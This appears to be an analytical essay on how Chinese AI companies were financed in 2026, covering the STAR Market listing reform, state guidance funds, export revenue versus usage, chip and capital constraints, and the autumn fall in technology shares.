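Both general models and models for a single industry qualify. A company can support its case with its ranking in major Chinese and foreign evaluations over the past year, its number of users, how often they use the model, or its downloads. There is no minimum for any of these measures or for "large-scale use" itself. The exchange therefore has a lot of discretion over which AI companies can list, since a model maker has to persuade officials that its model is used widely enough, whereas a drug developer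 has to pass a particular stage of testing.

The market value condition is also easier to meet in a boom, when a company may reach 4 billion yuan because investors are paying more, even if its technology hasn't improved. The best-known developers are far above the threshold. Moonshot was valued at $35 billion in July, nearly 60 times the required amount.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's explanatory note to the rules (*起草说明*) lists investment by experienced professional institutions as an important factor in judging a company's standing. This is sensible, because specialists may be able to tell a good model from a bad one. But it also means that when a well-known fund buys shares in a company, it improves the company's chance of listing and so its own chance of selling those shares.

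The leading developers may not need the fifth standard. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was just above the 300 million yuan required by the fourth standard, and Moonshot's recurring revenue was several times higher by June 2026. Unprofitable companies had often listed under the other standards. Huanqiu (2026), the Chinese-language site of Global Times, counts 62 companies that had listed on the STAR Market before making a profit, about three times as many as had used the fifth standard by mid-2025. For the leading developers, the new rules mattered mostly as a sign that regulators wanted them to list. The rules could be more useful to a smaller company with a specialised model and little revenue.

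The rules are less clear about companies that build products on another company's model. "Model applications" are an eligible business, but an applicant also needs a leading technology and a large-model product of its own. Robot makers don't obviously qualify either, although the regulator separately promised to support more listings in embodied intelligence, quantum technology and biomanufacturing.

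This part of the reform supports Wang's argument. An applicant must work in an area that state policy encourages, and leading a national AI task can count as proof of good technology. The state is choosing which industries get easier access to the public's savings, much as it chose which industries its guidance funds would invest in.

### Faster approvals and the steps of July and August

Regulators also shortened the wait for IPO approval. Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026) described the robot maker Unitree's review as one of the year's fastest. The memory-chip maker CXMT was the first company to complete a pilot "preliminary review", in which a company settles the main questions with regulators before it formally applies. Part of the speed therefore comes from counting review time from the formal application, which leaves out the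 preliminary stage. The preliminary review still helps companies by letting them fix problems before the public application begins.

CXMT listed on the STAR Market on 27 July and raised $9.8 billion, the second-largest offering ever on a mainland exchange. Its shares closed 466% above the offer price on the first day (Sunil, 2026, *China channels $28 trillion capital markets into AI race with US*). At that price, the shares CXMT had sold for $9.8 billion were worth about $55 billion, but the company received none of the $46 billion difference.

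China tends to keep offer prices low to protect small investors from early losses, but this protects only those who get shares at the offer price. Anyone who bought CXMT shares at the first day's close paid more than five and a half times that price. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, thought government policy and the small number of shares on sale were supporting the price more than fundamentals were. CXMT could hardly have sold the whole offering at the closing price, but a higher offer price would have directed more of the public's money to the factory and less to the investors lucky enough to get shares in the offering.

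Shanghai added its own measures on 30 June, issued by nine city and national bodies. They included funds for "choke point" technologies that foreign governments could cut off, new channels for yuan held outside the mainland, and support for unprofitable AI and nuclear fusion companies that want to list (Nurmamat, 2026, *Shanghai to launch ‘choke point’ tech funds, relax some pre-profit listing rules*). The first section of the measures is about helping early-stage investors lead funding rounds and set prices. The city can't write the STAR Market's listing rules, so its promises about listings probably added little to the rules of 17 June. The new funds may matter more because they give companies money before they are ready to list.

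In August, Bloomberg described these changes as part of a wider effort to steer China's $28 trillion stock and bond markets towards technology. According to Sunil's summary, Chinese technology companies had raised about $217 billion from those markets over the previous couple of years, less than a sixth of what American technology companies raised. Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management said that if the state doesn't supply the money, "the capital ultimately has to come from the market".

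Several AI companies were already preparing or considering listings. On 29 May, less than five months after listing in Hong Kong, MiniMax signed an agreement to prepare for a mainland listing, and Zhipu was preparing one too, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek was considering a listing on the STAR Market, possibly as early as the second quarter of 2027, and that Moonshot was moving toward one in Hong Kong. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, argued that Chinese developers would need private credit as well as listings, because they had access to only about a tenth of the money available to American developers.

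### Whether Mythos prompted the reforms

The new listing rules came out on 17 June, two months after Anthropic previewed Mythos. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the rules were China's response, and two events in the week before their release strengthen that impression. On 12 June Anthropic cut off all customers' access to two of its models, including Mythos 5, on the orders of the US government, and it restored access on 1 July, according to Caixin's *Anthropic最强模型解除出口限制 新模型价格不变但成本增高* (2026). On 16 June nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended a seminar about Mythos, Trivium China (2026) reported.

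But the seminar was about the risks Mythos posed to the financial system, not how to finance Chinese rivals to it. The listing reform also predated the preview. In its note, the exchange traces the reform to the regulator's June 2025 decision and the March 2026 five-year plan. The exchange had already extended the standard to rocket companies, and it says it researched the AI industry and consulted before drafting the rules. MiniMax had started preparing its mainland listing before the rules came out.

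An official note would not necessarily mention a foreign rival, so Mythos may still have made officials move faster or give AI more attention. The evidence that it affected other policies is better. In July, Chinese authorities talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the country's best models, and The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) gives concern about models such as Mythos as one reason. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported private anxiety about a powerful model that China could not use.

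Mythos also seems to have prompted DeepSeek's fundraising, but one company's motive is weak evidence of why regulators changed the listing rules. A broader rivalry with the United States is more likely to have influenced them. The Standard's *China to support IPOs by future industry startups large model companies* discussed the June announcements alongside the large listings that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning or carrying out in New York.

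Shanghai also had reason to make the change because mainland exchanges had few AI companies for investors to buy, as Li Qiusuo, a strategist at the investment bank CICC, told Zan Xiuli (2026) in the China Securities Journal. China's first two model makers to go public had listed in Hong Kong. CICC stood to gain from the change, because banks earn fees from listings and it had been preparing Zhipu's since 2025.

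### Selling to another investor or another company

Investors who can't wait for a listing can exit in other ways, but these were much less common in 2026. In the first half of the year, mergers and acquisitions made up about 15% of exits, and sales to other investors, buybacks and all other routes made up another 16%, according to Huxiu. Huxiu must count each investor's exit separately, because its total for listings is far higher than the number of companies that could have gone public in six months.

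Buybacks alone made up about a quarter of exits in 2025, by Zero2IPO's count. If the two counts use the same categories, the share of buybacks fell by at least nine percentage points, which would fit with the reopened stock market taking some pressure off founders. But the total number of exits did not rise, as the half-year's figure was slightly less than half of the 2025 total.

A sale of existing shares gives an early fund cash, but the new holder must later find its own way to cash out. An acquisition avoids this if the buyer wants the company's technology or staff for its own business. China's large technology groups are the obvious buyers, and many already own stakes. Before the January listings, subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba were major investors in MiniMax, and Tencent and Meituan had invested in Zhipu, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. But these groups also develop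 competing models, and a small stake already gives them a share of a company's success, so they have less reason to pay tens of billions of dollars for the whole company.

Foreign buyers could have added competition, but the Manus case showed how little investors could count on them. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. It began in China and had moved its headquarters to Singapore by the time Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The deal looked like a fast and complete exit for its investors. Chinese regulators then ordered the parties to undo it, and in August 2026 some of the former investors bought Manus back from Meta, according to Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026).

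Moving to Singapore had not put Manus out of the regulators' reach. The Information reported that Moonshot and other companies considered restructuring after the reversal. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) notes that Manus recovered well enough to raise $500 million by October. But a funding round puts money into the company, whereas the sale to Meta had been a way for investors to cash out. The state made AI investors more dependent on Chinese and Hong Kong shareholders by blocking a foreign sale while opening the STAR Market wider.

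### Research money or a transfer of risk

Supporters of the listing reform see it as a way to pay for research that takes years. Peng Zhaohui of Ping An Securities told Zan that a profit-based listing test does not suit large-model companies, because they spend heavily on research and become profitable late. Listed shares also have no repayment date. A venture fund has to close and may demand that the company buy back its shares, while a public shareholder who wants to leave has to sell to another investor, which takes no cash out of the company. In that respect, the stock market can supply the patient capital that guidance funds have struggled to provide.

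The less flattering interpretation is that the reform lets funds pass their risk to the public. A single listing can do this and also raise money for the company. In an invented example, Fund A owns 2 million shares of a company called Heron, which it bought at 10 yuan each, and Fund B owns 1 million, which it bought at 50. Heron lists by selling 1.1 million new shares to the public at 60 yuan, raising 66 million yuan for research. Chinese company law bars the funds from selling for a year, after which they sell all their shares to the public at the same price, for 180 million yuan.

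Public shareholders have paid 246 million yuan, but only 27% of it went to Heron. If the price falls to 15 yuan, they lose 184.5 million. About 50 million of that loss is on shares Heron sold to pay for research, and 135 million is on shares the funds sold. Fund B made a profit of 10 million by selling its stake, and would have lost 35 million if it had kept it.

The best argument for letting the funds sell is that they may use the money to back new companies, so the 180 million yuan is not necessarily lost to research. The argument depends on public shareholders paying a reasonable price, which they are poorly placed to judge. Even professional investors sometimes had only three days to decide on an AI company, and the listing rules rely on the company and its bank to explain the risk that its research or business plan will fail.

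To keep out inexperienced savers, the STAR Market's original trading rules required individuals to have at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts and two years' trading experience. Many people therefore couldn't buy shares directly, but the rules didn't protect those whose mutual funds or insurers bought for them. When a city's guidance fund sells its shares to these funds and insurers before the price falls, their savers bear the loss instead of the city.

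## The August 2026 argument and the replies to it

When Wang's article appeared in August 2026, the state was supplying most of the new money in Chinese venture funds, and regulators had just opened the stock market wider to AI companies. Wang's argument has five steps:

1. State funds drive the surge of investment in AI.
2. Their money passes through several layers of funds and officials, each wanting results within a few years. Investors therefore hurry, and they crowd into the fields Beijing favours.
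3. The crowding creates more AI companies, models and data centres than the home market can support.
4. Companies cut prices to survive. Cheap AI spreads through the Chinese economy, and companies that can't make money at home look for customers abroad.
5. Many investors lose money, but the surviving companies can compete worldwide. The system is a poor way to earn returns and an effective way to build an industry.

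Wang also argues that foreign governments that want to slow Chinese AI companies should restrict the companies' access to customers, because restricting their access to capital will achieve little.

The evidence for haste and crowding is fairly good, although short-lived private funds and a closed stock market also caused some of the haste. It is less certain whether state funds drive the surge, where the argument begins, and whether AI will repeat the export success of electric cars, where it ends.

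### How much of the boom is Beijing's doing

Wang illustrates the state's role with Unitree, a robot maker founded in Hangzhou in 2016 that was fairly obscure for years. After the industry ministry issued guidelines on humanoid robots in November 2023, Unitree raised nearly 1 billion yuan from Shenzhen Capital Group, the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund and private investors such as Meituan. State funds from Beijing and Shanghai invested later, as did Tencent and Alibaba. After Unitree's robots danced on state television's 2025 Spring Festival gala, some of its shares reportedly sold at a valuation above 15 billion yuan. When it applied to list on the STAR Market, it was seeking a valuation of 42 billion yuan.

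The timing fits Wang's account, but private investors were buying alongside the state funds and may have had their own reasons. Wang writes that state funding "counterfactually propelled" parts of the industry but offers no comparison to show what would have happened without it.

A boom would probably have reached China anyway. Investors worldwide put $255.5 billion into AI companies in the first quarter of 2026, most of it in the United States, according to PitchBook figures cited by Lee. Gu and colleagues report that the American boom changed investors' expectations of Chinese companies, making investors more willing to pay for a chance of owning one of a few eventual winners, regardless of its current profits.

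A better test is to compare the parts of Chinese AI that got a lot of state money with those that got little. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, allows this comparison. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the study, reports that guidance funds and government investment platforms supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023. Banks, most of them state-owned, supplied another 14%. Private investors supplied most of the money for large models and AI applications.

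Yet the model makers Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, about twenty times the 9 billion they raised in 2025. One of the boom's steepest rises in funding therefore came in a field where state money was relatively scarce, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that state funds drove the boom.

Wang could answer that the state influences private investors without paying for everything itself. Huxiu notes that investors accept Moonshot's high valuation because of what its shares might fetch after a listing. In 2026, Chinese regulators made listings easier for AI companies. But Moonshot has been working toward a listing in Hong Kong, which opened its own route for such companies in 2023.

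State funding also does not closely match China's competitive strengths. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners at each level of the AI industry.

| Part of the industry | State money in equity funding since 2023 | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Over 60%, including the banks | G7 and partners (semiconductors) |
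| Cloud computing | About 30%, from direct government investment | G7 and partners |
| Models | Mostly private | Level |
| Applications | Mostly private | G7 and partners |

China is level in models, which private investors mostly paid for, and well behind in semiconductors, where the state has given the most support. This doesn't show that state money does harm, because a government trying to catch up will spend most where it is furthest behind and private investors are least willing to invest. The chip money also seems to be producing companies with real sales. Moore Threads, a Chinese rival to Nvidia, had revenue of 1.74 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 147% on a year earlier, and nearly eliminated its loss, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). American limits on Nvidia's sales to China have presumably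 also sent customers to Moore Threads.

In *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) find a similar division across the whole venture market. Government investors choose roughly the same mix of industries as private ones but lean more towards manufacturing. The state therefore probably influences robots and chips more than software.

### Price wars and the registry of models

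Even if state money created too many AI companies, it may not have caused the price cuts that Wang says followed. Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. ByteDance earns its money from advertising and e-commerce and did not need a guidance fund to pay for a price war. The cuts hurt smaller model makers, some of which had state investors.

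Lin does not deny that government matters. More than thirty provincial governments back their own AI companies, and in its development plan, Anhui province gives competition with other regions as its reason for investing. Lin objects to treating all this as Beijing's plan. Wang also describes local officials pursuing their own careers, so he and Lin differ mostly in how much they attribute to private rivalry.

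Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, reached a conclusion close to Lin's from different evidence. Chinese regulators require companies to file AI models before offering them to the public. Qian analysed more than 6,000 filings made up to November 2025 and called the result "a free-for-all, not a central plan". The analysis was written for ChinaTalk, the newsletter that later published Wang's article. Private companies dominated the filings, while state telecommunications companies, universities and hospitals mostly built or used specialised tools, such as a model for civil engineers.

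The filings also suggest that developers were copying each other less than in the Hundred Model War of 2023. Qian finds that by 2025 most leading developers had branched out into areas such as video, shopping, office software or virtual presenters for live broadcasts.

The registry is a poor guide to the state's importance as an investor, though. It records who filed a model but not who paid for it, so a private company with three state shareholders still counts as private. It also treats all versions of a model as one entry and leaves out military work, companies' internal systems and products offered only abroad.

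Qian's evidence shows that governments affected the number of models filed. Five provinces account for over 80% of the models, and cities there pay companies for filing them. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025, and Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for certain large models. Qian suspects that some companies filed models partly to collect the money, and calls the result a hybrid of market and state. A reward of 5 million yuan (about $715,000) can determine where a small company sets up, but it can't have mattered much to Moonshot, whose July funding round was almost 5,000 times as large.

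This suggests that government money helped chips, data centres and probably robots a great deal. The leading model makers benefited more from the global boom, the profits of the large technology groups and private investors hoping for a listing. The first step of Wang's argument is therefore too broad.

### Whether waste and success both count as proof

Wang treats inflated valuations, crowding and mass closures as signs of industrial policy at work. If strong exporters emerge, they will also count in the policy's favour. Wang's argument may be impossible to disprove, because both failure and success would support it.

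The official slogan that Wang cites, "effective market and capable government", has the same problem, because anyone using it can count the failure of weak companies as evidence of an effective market and the appearance of strong ones as evidence of a capable government.

Both claims can be true at once, as the solar industry showed. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) likewise describes how China has nurtured competitive high-tech industries while suffering weak demand and destructive competition between local governments. It is difficult to decide which observations should change our minds.

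Suppose a reader thinks the policy is equally likely to be building a lasting AI industry or only inflating prices. If a wave of closures is 90% likely in either case, seeing one should not change the reader's estimate. Profitable exports are more informative. Suppose they are 60% likely within five years if the policy is building an industry and 15% likely if it isn't. Seeing them would raise the probability that it is building one from 50% to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. Not seeing them would lower it to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.85), or 32%. The percentages are invented, but closures and overcapacity are weak evidence because a bubble and a successful industrial policy would both produce them.

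Wang's argument would be hard to defend if the surviving AI companies still couldn't cover their costs several years from now. It would also be weaker if the companies with the least state money turned out to be the best exporters, and there are slight early signs of this among the model makers.

Xinhua, China's official news agency, goes further than Wang and rejects investors' returns as a test of progress. Its *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026) asks whether progress should be measured by technology and usefulness instead, and reports that over 30% of large industrial companies in China have adopted AI. This is some evidence that cheap AI is spreading through the economy, as Wang says, although "adopted" can cover anything from a chatbot on a website to a rebuilt production line.

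Xinhua also asks why foreign governments would try to contain Chinese AI if it were merely a bubble. But governments restrict chips because of what the technology can do, and companies with an important technology can still have overpriced shares, as American internet companies did in 2000.

### AI exports: much use, little revenue

Wang's evidence that AI is starting to follow electric cars abroad is mainly about use. Wang reports that in February 2026 Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send work to many companies' models through one account. According to Xinhua, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens there in the week of 9 to 15 November and ranked first for the 29th week in a row. That streak began in late April, so the February lead must have lapsed for a while. According to China Money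 Network's *China’s AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026), a summary of Yap's Fortune commentary, Chinese models' share of token traffic has risen from 1.2% in 2024 to over half.

Downloads show the same trend. In March, Chinese models accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and overtook American ones.

Neither measure covers much of the market. OpenRouter's Chinese total is about 17 trillion tokens a day, less than a tenth of the 180 trillion that Doubao alone processed daily in June. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily and probably care more than most about price, while a bank that contracts directly with Anthropic doesn't appear in the data. Downloads are even harder to interpret, because one copy may serve a million people or nobody. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* agrees that Chinese open models seem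 to be pulling ahead in reach but notes that nobody has complete data on their use, since users can run them on any suitable computers.

The money looks very different. Rhodium Group's estimates of annual recurring revenue, as Huxiu reports them, show American companies far ahead.

| Company | Annual recurring revenue | Revenue from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | About $4 billion | Not given |
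| Alibaba | About $2.4 billion | Not given |
| Moonshot | About $1 billion | More than half |
| MiniMax | About $0.8 billion | 61% in the first half of 2026 |
| DeepSeek | About $0.5 billion | Not given |
| All Chinese models | About $10.7 billion | Not given |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | Not given |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | Not given |

Moonshot and MiniMax together earn roughly $1 billion a year abroad. Even if half of all Chinese model revenue came from foreign customers, foreign sales would total only about $5 billion. BYD alone exported more than a million vehicles in 2025, worth about $15 billion at an assumed $15,000 each.

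Low prices explain part of the gap between use and revenue. Huxiu cites estimates that a standard task costs between 4 cents and $1 on leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the best version of Claude. If Chinese models handle 60% of the tokens on a service and American models handle the rest at five times the price, the Chinese models account for 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 5), or 23%, of the revenue.

Much of that 23% may go to other companies. Many Chinese models are free to download, so any company with enough computers can run one and sell access to it. By November, about 20 other providers were charging less than Zhipu for use of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). BYD does not have this problem, because a competitor would have to build the cars itself.

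Free models bring other benefits. In *Two Loops*, written for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Fortune (2026) describes the spread of Chinese models as a new kind of soft power. Alibaba can give Qwen away and earn money by renting out the computers that run it, but independent model makers have no such business.

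Some of them may still find a way to charge. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, so very few companies have the computers to run it. Moonshot has therefore been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for as much as 30% of what they earn from offering it. The talks were still early when Huxiu reported them, but a deal would show that a free model can bring in money from abroad.

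More fundamentally, overcapacity in AI models differs from overcapacity in cars. Chinese carmakers had spare factory capacity, so selling abroad cost them little extra. AI companies have plenty of models, and many data centres are partly idle, but the companies are short of the best chips. Sellers on a Chinese second-hand site have asked nearly $3 million for one of Nvidia's advanced servers, about eight times the American price. A Chinese company that serves foreign customers from its own computers has to use some of these scarce chips.

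This may be why prices have begun to rise. Most Chinese labs and cloud companies raised theirs in 2026, including DeepSeek in August, three months after it made a 75% cut permanent. Even so, Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's fell from 25% to 18%. DeepSeek reportedly has a gross margin of 83% on the model access it sells, so at least one company seems to have low costs as well as low prices. For Wang's comparison to hold, more companies would need to have both.

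Machines that use AI are much more like electric cars. WeRide, a company in Guangzhou, has robotaxi permits in eight countries and runs more than 100 vehicles in the Middle East, according to Wang. Gausium's cleaning robots work in European supermarkets, and Supcon runs AI inspection projects with the Saudi oil company Aramco. These companies can benefit from China's cheap parts and dense supplier networks, and customers have to pay for each machine. Goujon and colleagues consider China dominant in connected devices. But a hundred robotaxis is still a very small export business, and Wang acknowledges that AI exports have not reached the scale of electric car exports.

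### Whether money is the tighter limit

Wang writes that funding is not the "binding constraint" on Chinese AI, meaning that more money alone would not make the industry grow much faster. Rhodium Group's study nearly reaches the opposite conclusion. According to Stan (2026) in *China's AI financing gap*, Logan Wright told the New York Times that limits on finance "will be probably more decisive" in the long run than the shortage of chips.

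The study covers 13 companies and forecasts that Chinese spending on AI infrastructure will rise by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). American companies will spend about $800 billion on data centres. Rhodium Group describes all 13 companies as publicly listed, although Huawei is not. The Chinese total also appears to include ByteDance, which is neither listed nor among the 13.

Revenue from Chinese AI labs is less than 8% of this spending. The figure seems to come from dividing the $10.7 billion of model revenue by the $139 billion of spending, which gives 7.7%. The same calculation for the United States, counting revenue only from OpenAI and Anthropic, divides $105 billion by $800 billion and gives about 13%. Chinese companies therefore earn less per dollar of spending, but the gap is much smaller than the tenfold difference in revenue.

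The 8% figure also makes the investment look worse than it is, because it compares one year's revenue with spending on data centres that last for several years. If the equipment lasts five years, the 2026 spending comes to about 186 billion yuan a year, and the revenue of $10.7 billion (some 72 billion yuan) covers 38% of that. The shortfall is still large, even before counting electricity and staff. Some of the benefit also appears in other revenue. Tencent's advertising revenue grew by 22% in the second quarter, which the company attributes partly to AI making its advertisements more effective.

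For now the large groups are paying for AI with loans and money from their other businesses. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after running its business and paying for investment. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2* reports that Tencent's turned negative for the first time, at minus 13.8 billion yuan in the second quarter. But Tencent paid about 51 billion in advance for computing power that quarter, and without those payments its free cash flow would have been comfortably positive.

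Rhodium Group is more worried about the businesses that generate the cash. In 2025, 57% of the large cloud companies' revenue depended on Chinese consumers, who are spending cautiously. Profit at Alibaba's e-commerce arm fell 44% in its last financial year, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan.

Model makers have no profitable older business and little equipment to offer a bank as security, so they depend on selling shares. Rhodium Group therefore thinks their growth will depend on investor sentiment in the stock market. It expects any additional state money to go mainly to chips. That would leave model makers exposed at the point when, in Wang's account, the state would step in.

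DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to agree about money. According to a leaked transcript, he told investors, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now." Yap makes a similar argument. But in 2026, investors offered both DeepSeek and Moonshot more money than they had asked for. The two companies still had far less than OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in March alone.

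Chip shortages and money shortages are also hard to separate. Liang said DeepSeek would need four Huawei 950 chips to match one Nvidia GB300. A company that must buy four chips instead of one, or pay eight times the American price for a server, will run out of money sooner. In January, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026), executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had little chance of catching up and named American chip controls as a constraint. One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing for permission to buy Nvidia's chips.

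Rhodium Group's own numbers suggest that chips were a tighter limit than money until recently. Chinese AI spending grew by 33% in 2025, when chips were scarce, and the firm expects growth of 103% in 2026, partly because supplies have improved. When chips became available, the large groups found the money to buy them. American data-centre investment was about ten times China's in 2025 and is about six times China's in 2026, according to Rhodium Group figures cited in BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026).

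Finance could still become the tighter limit if spending keeps growing faster than cash flow. Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026) summarises an analysis by the rating agency Moody's, which finds that American companies can raise money on much better terms because their shares trade at higher valuations and they have a deeper bond market. But borrowing is cheap in China. The typical interest rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans was 2.8% in 2025, against an average of about 4.4% on the long-term bonds of the five big American cloud companies.

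Cytera (2026) suggests in *The AI Financial Fault Line* that China's approach may even survive a downturn better than America's. American groups borrowed a net $163 billion in the first half of 2026, which they must repay whether or not AI becomes profitable. Shareholders in a Chinese model maker cannot demand repayment unless they hold a redemption clause.

Chinese AI has hidden debts too. More than half of the computing-centre projects begun in the first half of 2026 used finance leases, in which a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator pays for it over time. One company in Sichuan sold its AI chips to leasing companies and rented them back, using the money to buy more chips. When it went bankrupt, 15 licensed leasing companies took losses and were left with chips whose resale value nobody could predict.

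Wang and Rhodium Group are partly talking about different things. Wang means that China has enough venture money to keep producing AI companies, which is plainly true. Rhodium Group means that these companies and the large groups may not be able to pay for computing on an American scale, which also looks right. Low revenue causes both problems, because AI companies would need less outside money if customers at home and abroad paid more.

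### Restricting markets instead of capital

Wang concludes that the American outbound investment rule and similar measures may slow Chinese AI slightly but are unlikely to change the outcome. Wang grants that the rule deprives Chinese companies of the contacts, management advice and prestige that American investors bring. Wang argues that governments that want to do more should limit access to their own markets.

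Wang has a good case when it comes to machines. A government can refuse a robotaxi a permit or stop a cleaning robot at customs. If it acted before Chinese companies had built up foreign sales, it could keep them out of its market fairly easily.

Model makers also depend on foreign customers more than their size suggests. Moonshot earns over half of its revenue abroad, so a ban in rich countries would hurt both the company and its valuation, because investors are paying for future growth. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google agree to share revenue from Kimi K3, the American government could stop the payments. Market restrictions would then worsen the shortage of money, so Wang's advice might work partly through the constraint that Wang considers unimportant.

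But if a government bars a Chinese company from selling access to its model, anyone who has downloaded the model can still use it, and local companies can still rent it out. The ban may satisfy a government worried about competition, because the Chinese developer would lose revenue, but not one worried about dependence or security. Banning the models themselves would be very hard to enforce and would deprive local businesses of cheap tools.

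ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would hardly be affected at first, because they pay for AI mostly with money they earn in China or borrow from banks. Even the generous estimate of $5 billion a year in foreign model revenue is less than 4% of the $139 billion that Chinese companies will spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

Chinese companies shut out of one market could also sell in others. BYD does not sell passenger cars in the United States and exports mainly to Europe, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Market restrictions would work only if many governments adopted them together, and Middle Eastern governments that have welcomed Chinese robotaxis have little reason to join. Beijing might also retaliate. It has discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models, which would help any government that wanted to keep them out.

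Wang barely considers the alternative of restricting computing power. In November 2026 the United States closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Tencent and Alibaba warned that the new limits would slow their AI growth. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, estimates that strictly enforcing all the chip controls and ending sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would widen the American lead in computing power from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027.

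These controls also deprive American companies of sales and give China more reason to make its own chips. Under strict enforcement, Goujon and Reynolds expect the American advantage in 2030 to be 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. The size of the advantage would therefore depend heavily on how well China's chipmakers perform, and the state has put the most money into chips.

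## The fall in technology shares and who bore the losses, July to December 2026

Chinese technology shares had already been falling for at least a month when Wang's article appeared in August 2026. The STAR 50, the main index of Shanghai's STAR Market, peaked at a close of 2,207.86 on 30 June, according to 第一财经's *今日股市0630丨科创50指数半年大涨超60% 下半年是否仍有空间？* (2026). It had risen by more than 60% since the start of the year, all of it since the end of March. Free Press Journal's *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value*, which uses Bloomberg data, puts the rise from April to June at about 75%.

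By 10 August the index had lost 21%. It recovered a little that month, but by mid-October it was nearly 40% below its peak. *China AI stock bubble bursts as STAR 50 plunges 40%* (Chang, 2026) put the loss of market value at about $480 billion. By 21 November the fall had reached 44%, according to *The AI bust is a growing threat to China's economy* (Ma, 2026). The index then rose sharply after the government promised support. On 1 December it closed at 1,371.68 (金融界, *A股收评：科技股反弹行情降温 科创50指数跌3.54％ 全市场超3900只个股下跌*, 2026), which was 38% below the peak. It lost more than 1% on 3 December and another 1.6% the next day.

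The STAR 50 rose 75% and then fell 44%, which left it in late November about 2% below its level at the end of March. Investors who bought at the end of March and held on had lost almost nothing, while those who bought in June had lost heavily.

At the peak, the companies in the index traded at more than 80 times the profits analysts expected for the next year. By mid-October the multiple had fallen to a little over 40. *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026) gives much higher multiples, nearly 250 at the peak and about 100 in late October, because it uses current profits instead of forecasts.

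Both multiples fell by more than share prices did. If prices fall by 40% and the multiple halves, expected profits have risen by about 20%. So prices fell mostly because investors would pay less for each yuan of profit, and profits did not collapse. That is better evidence that shares were overpriced in June than the fall in prices alone, although investors may have stopped believing the profit forecasts, and changes in the index's membership can distort the comparison.

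### Global and Chinese causes

The fall was far from even across the Chinese market.

| Index | 30 June | 1 December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChiNext (growth companies in Shenzhen) | 4,342.71 | 2,469.09 | −43% |
| STAR 50 | 2,207.86 | 1,371.68 | −38% |
| Shenzhen Component | 16,205.56 | 11,001.46 | −32% |
| Shanghai Composite | 4,094.40 | 3,653.22 | −11% |

The Shanghai Composite, which is weighted heavily toward banks and other older companies, lost only about a tenth of its value. Investors were mainly selling technology shares, not Chinese shares in general.

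American technology shares also fell, but by much less. On 21 November the Nasdaq was 18% below its record, while the STAR 50 was 44% below its peak. That left the STAR 50 32% lower than if it had only matched the Nasdaq's fall. This rough calculation probably overstates how much of the fall was specific to China, because expensive shares tend to drop furthest in any sell-off, and in October the STAR 50 still traded at about twice the Nasdaq 100's multiple of expected profits.

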